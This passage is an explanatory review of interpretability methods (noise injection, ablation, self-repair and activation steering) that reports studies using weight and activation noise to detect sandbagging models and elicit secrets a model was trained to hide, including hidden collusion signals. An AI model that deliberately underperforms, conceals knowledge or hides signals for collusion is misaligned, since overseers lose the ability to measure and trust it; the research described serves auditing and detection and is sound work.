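Their explanation is that a pretrained model is a compromise between many tasks. A random change that helps with one task tends to hurt others, and this specialization increases with model size. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After the network was trained on several kinds of curve, including waves and straight lines, many small random changes to its weights made it better at continuing a straight line. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect at this, so noise didn't help. Small changes to an untrained network's weights had almost no effect on its predictions.

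Some of the gains in language models came from correct formatting rather than a new skill. Gan and Isola tried 3,000 random changes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, kept the best 50, and had the resulting models vote on the answer to each GSM8K question. The vote was right on 86.7% of the questions. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, for example without the required tag before the number. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

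The formatting gains matter for an auditor because they look like a hidden ability. The original model could already solve those problems, but its score did not show this until noise was added. This can happen without the model concealing anything. MMLU may be less prone to it because its answers are single letters, which could be one reason Tice and colleagues saw so little improvement in normal models.

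### Shortfalls that nobody intended

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested weight noise on two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that underperformed on some tasks and were harder to detect. The team could switch the underperformance off for comparison. They used low-rank noise, which limits the random change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. This noise had reproduced the earlier results on simpler underperforming models, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2, so the different kind of noise probably doesn't explain the results on these two models.

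On the harder models, the average ratio was 1.094 for tasks on which they underperformed and 1.038 for tasks on which they did well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to be much use to an auditor. If the reported spreads of 0.116 and 0.076 are standard deviations and the ratios roughly follow bell curves, a random task from the first group has a higher ratio than a random task from the second only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taylor and colleagues also took the maximum over all noise levels and seeds, so some of the improvement in both groups is probably luck.

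One of the two models reached a ratio of 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But noise also raised its scores, often by slightly less, when the underperformance was switched off. The other model improved significantly on the same two tests, although nobody had intended it to underperform on either.

To find out what the ratio measured, the team compared it with how far each model scored below the original Llama model on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar whether the underperformance was switched on or off. Fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's performance, and noise seems to repair some of that damage too. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method detects performance shortfalls in general, and that its results are mostly not diagnostic of sandbagging.

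Part of that correlation comes from the arithmetic. A low score without noise increases both the shortfall and the ratio, which divides by that score. The correlation may therefore overstate how reliably noise recovers lost ability. It also doesn't support using noise as a detector, because the arithmetic is the same for intended and unintended shortfalls.

This evidence comes from only two models with a common ancestor, and other kinds of underperformance could be more fragile. The researchers also already knew which models underperformed and on which tasks. An auditor without that knowledge would find the results harder to interpret.

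### Noise in the activations

Activation noise has had some success with short answers. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added random vectors of a fixed length at layer 7 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one experiment, the prompt contained worked examples with a square after each correct answer. The model then usually chose a wrong answer if a square followed it, but seldom mentioned the square when asked to explain its choice. It mentioned the square more often with noise. When Roger removed the squares from the prompt, the model never mentioned one, so the noise was not simply making it talk about squares. However, the model could still have been describing the prompt without any access to what had caused its choice.

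Longer answers were much harder to recover. Roger gave 32 multi-step reasoning problems to a model that underperformed on mathematics. Noise did not help at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement, roughly what luck would produce, since each problem counts for 3 percentage points. Roger also tried using noise to generate correct solutions for further training, but this never really helped either.

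When the underperformance was switched off, the same model performed well until the noise became too large, and it tolerated less noise at later layers. So smaller amounts of noise left the ability intact, but they did not remove the underperformance. Some directions may work better than random noise. In a reply to Roger's post, another researcher reported raising a similar model's score from 3% to 23% with a vector found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions that strongly change a later layer's activations.

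*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result for three models trained to keep a piece of information secret. The researchers tried noise of different sizes at different layers, then gave an auditor the answers each model produced under its best setting. These answers did not make the auditor significantly better at discovering the secrets.

Roger argues that even rare successes could be valuable if someone can check them. If a model is hiding a signal that it could use to collude with another model, and noise makes it reveal the signal once in 10,000 attempts, a program could test every candidate and keep the one that works. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter when noise is used to search in this way, but it matters a great deal when the auditor has only a score to go on.

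### What a rise in the score establishes

Random noise contains no information about the test questions. If adding noise raises a model's score well above both chance and its original score, even on questions that were not used to choose the noise, the improvement must come from something that training had already put into the weights. In that sense the ability is present, although the unaltered model does not show it on the test.

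A higher score under noise doesn't show why the model scored low without it. The model might have underperformed deliberately, but it might also have used the wrong answer format, been fine-tuned carelessly, or have weights that are a compromise between conflicting tasks. Noise can raise the score in all of these cases. The increase also doesn't show how the unaltered model produces its low score, because the noise has changed the mechanism responsible. A model that could detect the noise might also respond to it in ways unrelated to the original test.

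If a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a rise in score when noise is added is reason enough to treat the model as more capable than its original score suggested, provided the rise holds up on new questions. But an accusation of sandbagging needs evidence of why the score rose, and the size of the rise doesn't provide that.

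## Removing components and the appearance of self-repair

Random noise disturbs many parts of a network at once, so researchers can't tell which part changed the output. Ablation instead replaces the output of only one component. How much performance drops depends on the replacement value and on how later components respond to it. In language models, later components often seem to make up for part of the drop, which researchers call self-repair.

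### What goes in the component's place

To remove an attention head, a researcher has to replace its output with another value, because later layers take that output as part of their input.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | None |
| Mean ablation | The average of A over many inputs | Whatever those inputs have in common |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | What the inputs have in common, plus details of x′ |
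| Counterfactual ablation | A(x*), where x* is a near copy of x with one crucial detail changed | Everything that x and x* share |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a that minimizes the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)) | Whatever constant is most useful for the task |
| Gaussian corruption | A(x) + z, where z is random noise | A blurred version of A(x) |

In the row for optimal ablation, M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two.

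Zero ablation removes the most information. A head's output may carry information that later layers need on every prompt, such as that the next word should be a name, and zero ablation removes that too. Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

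Any of these replacements can take the network off-distribution. Replacing an activation with zero often reduces the norm of the residual stream. An average can be a value that no input produces. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the weekdays form a ring, and their average falls in its empty middle. A resampled value is natural but, like any patched activation, may be inconsistent with the rest of the run. Counterfactual ablation reduces this inconsistency because the two prompts share most of their words. Optimal ablation chooses a constant only to keep the output close to normal, so the constant may be far from any natural activation and could even work through a pathway that the network normally doesn't use.

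### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input, and it is the only part of the damage that measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the effect of false information that the replacement value adds. This information may make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers in a state that no training input produced.

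They argue for optimal ablation by comparing the damage each method causes. Let g(a) be the average damage from fixing the component at a. Zero ablation causes damage g(0), mean ablation causes g at the component's mean, and resample ablation causes the average of g over many values. None of these can be smaller than the minimum of g, which optimal ablation looks for by gradient descent. All four methods delete everything the component carried about the input, so any damage above the minimum must come from spoofing.

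They measured the difference on a task common in this literature, in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this reasoning, most of the damage measured with the older methods comes from the replacement value.

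Ablation methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the reference because its replacement values are the most consistent with the rest of the run. The rank correlation with that reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

A component can score low under optimal ablation and still be needed. If a head gives the same useful output on every prompt in the task, the best constant to replace it with is that output, so ablating the head doesn't increase the loss.

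Gaussian corruption raises a similar problem in causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. Take the prompt "The Colosseum stands in the city of". The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors with which the residual stream starts, and the probability of "Rome" falls. The researcher then repeats the noisy run with one component's original activation restored, and calculates how much of the lost probability returns:

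recovered share = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

In each coordinate, the noise has three times the standard deviation of natural embeddings, so a typical corrupted embedding is about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average embedding as a natural one. But the noise is added to the original embedding, so some information about the subject survives.

Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant and compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL. The correct answer's average probability fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. After the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. After noise, no group of five neighbouring attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Factual recall looked concentrated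 in a few layers with the constant and spread across many with noise. The more concentrated result is more useful if it is correct, but the constant may be unnatural too, so the result could still be misleading.

### Scores for whole circuits

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that supposedly does most of the work on a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. Their faithfulness score compares the logits of the right and wrong names:

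faithfulness = 100 × (right − wrong, with everything else ablated) / (right − wrong, in the full model)

The circuit scored 87% when Wang and colleagues ablated the outputs of whole heads. Miller and colleagues varied the test in ways that all seemed reasonable, and the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. When they ablated connections between heads instead, which fits the original description of the circuit better, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. With mean ablation, scores rose steadily as more prompts were included in the average.

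The circuit's score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone does so by 3 and by 1. Dividing the average gaps gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit's scores varied so widely between prompts that its average was good even though it did not match the model on many of them.

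The cause is clearer in a model with a known algorithm. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer that a program had compiled from written instructions instead of training it. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Both results are correct, and the choice of method depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next needs a method that removes that prediction, while someone who wants to know how it selects between two names does not.

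Li and Janson found that the choice of ablation method also affects how good a hand-traced circuit looks. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task looks close to the best available with optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size found by an automated search did 29% less damage. It looks poor with the other methods, where the search found smaller circuits that did 84% to 85% less damage.

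Some broader conclusions hold even when ablated components are replaced with a different value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLPs, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half the examples of that task. But these circuits weren't specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons had less reuse across examples but were more task-specific, with corresponding figures of 3.9% and 29.4 points.

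They obtained these results with zero ablation and then repeated the tests with mean ablation. For circuits of whole components, accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97, and the contrast with neurons remained. The replacement value can therefore change an exact score or the rank of a single head without reversing a contrast this large. The method for selecting the circuit mattered more. Circuits that two selection methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks shared 56%.

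### Lesions to the weights

Researchers can also damage the weights. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did this to five models with about a billion parameters each. Each time, they set between 25% and 100% of the entries in one weight matrix in one layer to zero, then had the model respond to 20 prompts. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check more than 112,000 outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the language impairment that can follow brain damage.

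The effect of a full lesion depends on the matrix. Zeroing any of the three matrices in an MLP makes its output zero, which is equivalent to zero ablation. Zeroing the attention query matrix leaves the heads working but makes them attend equally to every token so far.

Lesions to MLPs and to attention caused similar amounts of damage, with at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of responses respectively. The mix of symptoms showed a small but reliable difference. MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the sound structure of words. Measured across the rates of 21 symptoms, the distance between the two mixes was 3.73 percentage points (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66), and it rose to 8.05 points for full lesions.

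To check whether using zeros had caused this pattern, Roll and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on one model, setting the damaged weights to their average value instead, and got similar results. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to zeros, but both replacements take the network far from its trained state, so they treat the symptoms as the result of a stress test, not as a description of what each component normally does.

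They also warn against interpreting the symptoms as human aphasia. The lesioned models got stuck in repetition far more often than people with aphasia did, and produced speech with unclear meaning much less often.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damage to several layers at once did. One explanation is that the other layers can compensate when only one is damaged. Researchers have examined how this might happen through experiments on individual heads and layers.

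### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token, without passing through any later layer. If the later layers did not react to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define self-repair as the difference:

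self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Wang and colleagues had already seen something like this in the name circuit. Several heads, called name movers, copy the right name towards the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to do much the same thing. Two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right name, also lowered it less. The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.

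McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which shows that dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as one about which sport a named player plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one.

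They also found a second response in some late MLPs, which lower the logit of the model's current top token. When the team ablated an attention layer that had raised this logit, these MLPs lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

Self-repair is puzzling because no layer goes missing in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of the network, which would make redundancy useful.

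### Normalization and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating one head at a time in several model families. Self-repair was widespread but varied greatly from token to token. The model sometimes recovered almost nothing, but on other tokens it predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

Part of the effect needs no later head or MLP. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. If the new divisor is S′, every remaining contribution grows by a factor of S/S′, and the correct token's logit changes by

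(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The drop is less than half the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

On the tokens where one head of a small model mattered most, the normalization divisor shrank 90.66% of the time under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and every time under zero ablation. Zeroing a head that had been helping sometimes raised the correct token's logit. The choice of replacement for a head's output therefore affects how much self-repair a researcher sees. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

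They traced another part of the self-repair to individual neurons in the last MLP. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Anyone comparing this drop with the head's direct effect of x would count 0.7x of self-repair.

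A few neurons often accounted for a large share of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But which neurons did this varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They also warned that much of it might be an uninteresting consequence of putting the model in states that no input could produce.

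### How one component's effect depends on the others

An ablation score also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure this dependence in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by patching in both directions. In one direction, they run the model on a normal prompt, insert a component's activation from an altered prompt, and record the loss. In the other, they run it on the altered prompt, insert the component's normal activation, and record the gain. If the components' effects added up, the loss and the gain would be equal, so they define the interaction as the loss minus the gain.

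Two toy networks illustrate what the sign of the interaction can mean. Suppose two components each output 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. If the network outputs the larger of the two values, removing one component from the normal run changes nothing, while restoring one in the altered run raises the output by 1. The interaction, which is the drop from removal minus the gain from restoration, is −1, and ablating the components one at a time would reveal neither. If the network outputs their product, removing either one lowers the output by 1 and restoring either one alone changes nothing, so the interaction is +1.

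GPT-2's name circuit contains both patterns. Restoring one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, increased the model's preference for the right name by 2.575, the largest gain of any head. Removing it reduced the preference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. The heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern: removing them did damage, but restoring them gained almost nothing, because the altered prompts contained three different names and so had no repetition to detect.

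Only some of the backup heads behave as their name suggests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined four that closely resemble name movers, and three of them (heads 1 and 10 in layer 10 and head 0 in layer 9) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Other heads did act as backups. The effect of removing head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Head 2 in layer 11 normally hurt the model's performance on this task, but helped after the same ablation.

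The contribution of a large group of heads can depend on which other heads are running. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit reduced the preference for the right name by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model reduced it by only 3.68. The reduction was smaller with all heads ablated on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads helped with the circuit intact but pushed the output towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

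Interactions vanish if the later layers respond linearly between the two prompts' activations, and they tend to grow with the distance between those activations. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by loss and by gain gave similar results when the altered prompt only swapped the two names (rank correlation 0.919). The correlation fell to 0.509 when the altered prompt used unrelated names, and it was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Interactions were essentially absent from 99 of 129 compiled transformers in a standard collection, so ablation may look more reliable on compiled models than it is on trained ones.

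### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. In this account, the components that seem to compensate already oppose a signal in the unaltered model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition to it, and that change looks like repair.

One study examined how four models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classify statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of the judgment. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's total preference for the right answers.

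Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher fixes the neuron at v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint between the two, where it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is processing.

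If the activations are 4 and 0, then m is 2 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 2/(−4), or −1. This performs a full swap rather than removing the signal, so later layers receive the signal for the opposite verdict. If the activations are 4 and 3, then m is 3.5 and Δ is −1, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −7, far outside the pair's natural range of −1 to 1. For the partner statement, where the neuron starts at 3, the dose is +7, which exaggerates the existing signal.

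With mean ablation the dose varies less, but a single replacement value still produces a different dose for each prompt. If the average activation is 2.5, the dose for the statement with activation 4 is +0.25 in the first pair and −2 in the second. A large dose doesn't always mean an impossible activation. The neuron reaches zero naturally in the first pair, and zero is extreme for the second pair only because its two activations are close together.

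Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a series of doses and measured how much later units contributed to the verdict at each one. These units were mostly single neurons, along with some directions from the weights of heads and MLPs. To measure a unit's contribution, the team gave it the activation it had on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the right answer disappeared. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution E followed roughly a straight line:

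E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its sensitivity to the core. The team calls a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the unaltered model the unit contributes −2, so it opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4. A researcher who compared only the unaltered and ablated models would see a harmful unit become helpful, and might conclude that the ablation had switched it on.

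The shape of the response can separate these explanations. A unit that switches on when the signal is lost should stay level until the dose passes some threshold, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the dose. The team fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²) at the new doses, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range of response. This is good evidence against a sharp switch but weaker evidence for an exact line, since the new doses lay between the old ones and many smooth curves would have passed the same test. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the lines don't cover the extreme doses that zero ablation can produce.

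Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because the team selected units whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity.

The weights partly predicted the strength of the link. For each unit, the team measured how closely the direction the core writes to in the residual stream matches the directions the unit reads from. Units with a closer match tended to respond more strongly to the dose, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. This supports the claim that the link exists before any ablation. However, the match predicts only the order of the strengths and cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

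### Standing opposition or a reaction to damage

Some earlier findings fit this account. The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues described and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found already opposed a signal before anyone removed it. But those studies only compared runs with and without a component, and two measurements cannot show whether the response changes linearly with the dose or switches abruptly. The main advance is therefore testing a series of doses.

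The formula also allows for backup heads that seem idle until an ablation, though they are a harder case. If own is 2 and γ is −2, a unit contributes 2 when the core is neutral but nothing in the unaltered model, where its opposition to the core cancels the support it gives for other reasons. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Consistent with this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions in this circuit grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved a head's activation.

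Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization, while Rushing and Nanda give a rough figure of 30%. Both estimates could be right, because the interventions differ. Replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text usually makes the residual stream smaller, but swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's does not necessarily do so. If both are right, standing opposition cannot be the only source of self-repair, because normalization amplifies whatever remains in the stream, which involves no opposition.

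The dose account is well supported for one kind of compensation, but the experiments do not show that it explains self-repair in general. They cover two tasks, each with a single-token answer, and the four larger models have at most 9 billion parameters. No one has yet run the same test while a model writes a paragraph, where each altered token would change the input for the next.

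## Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs, whereas ablation removes something. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α is its strength, usually at one layer and at every token. The later layers then run as normal. If the text turns to weddings, that may be evidence that v is how the model represents weddings. How good the evidence is depends on how the researcher found v, how large α was and what other directions would have done.

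### Finding a direction

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. To get a direction for baseball, a researcher runs the model on texts about baseball and on texts about other things, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Whatever the two groups share cancels out. Whatever differs between them stays in v, including accidents such as longer sentences in one group.

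An SAE supplies many directions at once, without labelled texts. Researchers often steer with these by clamping, which holds one feature at a fixed value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. The researcher changes one weight in the SAE's reconstruction from z to c, then adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Everything except the changed weight cancels, so the result is

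h + (c − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that adjusts to each token. If a feature never exceeds 5 on ordinary text and a researcher clamps it at 50, the push is 50 where the feature is absent and 45 where it is already at its maximum.

A third option, used by MELBO, is to search for directions that have a large effect without choosing a concept first. The researcher learns what a direction does only by reading the steered text.

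### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known case of clamping involves a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, one of millions extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When Anthropic clamped this feature far above its natural maximum, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects and even described itself as the bridge.

Researchers had named the feature by looking at what activated it, and the name correctly predicted what would happen when they turned it up. This prediction could have failed, because a feature can track a topic without influencing what the model writes about it.

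The demonstration did not establish what the feature does at ordinary strength. A push that large, repeated at every token, would make bridge-related words likely almost anywhere, including after "I am", so the model's claim to be a bridge is poor evidence about how it represents itself. Turning the feature down on ordinary prompts about San Francisco would better test its everyday role. The bridge was also a single, striking feature out of millions, so the demonstration could not show how often a feature's label predicts its effect.

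### From no effect to incoherence

As the steering strength α grows, steering usually seems to do nothing at first, then has the intended effect, then ruins the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

Weak steering may appear to have no effect partly because of how researchers measure it. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning a concept are −6 without steering, and each unit of steering strength α adds 2. The concept then appears in 0.25% of responses at α = 0, 1.8% at 1, 12% at 2, 50% at 3 and 88% at 4. Someone reading twenty responses at each strength would probably see no mention of the concept until α = 2, even though the log-odds rise steadily from the start. An activation plateau can also mask the effect of small pushes, and this arithmetic doesn't rule that out.

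Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose an explanation of how steering's effects change with its strength, α. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct prompts with two prepared answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and computed the probability of each answer at many values of α. "Preference" is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model produces either answer, which is meant to measure whether it still writes a sensible review. Preference rose linearly with α for small pushes, then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0 and fell in both directions.

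They explain this with a validity factor D, which is at most 1 and shrinks as the push carries the activation away from the manifold:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

α₀ is the point where the steered path passes closest to the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity, D(α), falls. Preference is (sα + c)D(α) + b and utility is uD(α) + b′, where s, c, b, u and b′ are constants. If α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. With s = 2 and c = b = 0, preference at those strengths is 1.6, 2 and 1.6. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 doesn't increase preference because the later layers can no longer use the extra push.

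For steering vectors, the fitted curves explained 93% to 99% of the variation in preference and 97% to 99% in utility, depending on the model, the task and how the team had found the vector. The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Xu and colleagues fitted D separately for positive and negative pushes. This gives the preference formula nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula eight, enough to follow many smooth curves. They also inferred the distance from the manifold from the fit rather than measuring it. Utility falls whenever the model moves to some third answer, even if that answer is a good review worded differently. In some cases a small push raised utility slightly, which fits poorly with the assumption that the unsteered activation is already on the manifold. The formula therefore describes well how steering loses its effect, but it is weaker evidence about why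 this happens.

### Moving a steered activation back

If steered text becomes incoherent because the activation has left its usual region, moving the activation back should make the text coherent again. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They used two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each, they trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step, on a billion activations from the Llama model's middle layer as it processed web text.

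A diffusion model can correct a steered activation. The activation is first mixed half and half with random noise, and the model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The noise obscures the activation's details, and the model replaces them with details typical of real activations. Ideally, the intended concept is strong enough to survive this process.

In one example, steering with an SAE direction for scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". After correction, it wrote a readable but odd sentence about an association of testing methods. Across 500 SAE directions, corrected steering produced more of the described concept at the same level of fluency. Weaker steering would also have made the text more fluent, but Luo and colleagues compared the methods over a range of strengths, so weakening alone can't account for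 the gain. This supports the idea that some of the damage comes from activations leaving their normal distribution. The evidence comes from an intervention, whereas Xu and colleagues had only a curve.

The gain was greatest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. Luo and colleagues found that steering often needs a vector about as long as the activation, or longer.

The correction is far from complete. In the larger Llama, generated activations were closer to real ones than SAE reconstructions were, but still clearly different. Their distance from real activations, measured across the population, was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 2.60 between two samples of real activations. The diffusion model also handles one token at a time, so it can return an activation that would be normal in some text but doesn't fit the tokens around it. When the team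 steered the 8-billion-parameter model towards an "evil" persona, their sample answers scored 34 out of 100 for fluency both with and without correction. The corrected answers were more strongly in character but not well written.

### Steering along a curve

Another response is to stay on the manifold. A straight push from Monday towards Friday cuts across the middle of the ring of weekday averages that Wurgaft and colleagues found. This push is difference-of-means steering, where v is the Friday average minus the Monday average and α runs from 0 to 1.

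To follow the ring instead, the team took activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. They then did the same for the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per day and one for everything else, and they measured the distance between two such lists p and q as

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

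which is 0 when the lists match and 1 when they don't overlap. They repeated all this for months, letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and ages.

If the shape of the activations governs the answers, two points far apart on the activation curve should also be far apart on the output curve. The table gives the correlation between these two distances, with activation distance measured either along the curve or in a straight line. The last two columns show how far steering moved the outputs from the output curve. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

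| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order, without the jumps that steering along a straight line causes. Near the midpoint of a straight line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single answer. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with straight-line steering as with steering along the curve.

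The near-perfect correlations are due in large part to the method. The team connected the ages in order on both curves. If the steps along each curve are roughly equal, two ages ten years apart will be ten steps apart on both, whatever shape the curves have, and the correlation will be close to 1. The method also partly explains the orderly passage through the days, because the curve runs through the Tuesday average on its way from Monday to Wednesday. Curves through the same averages in a shuffled order would be a useful control.

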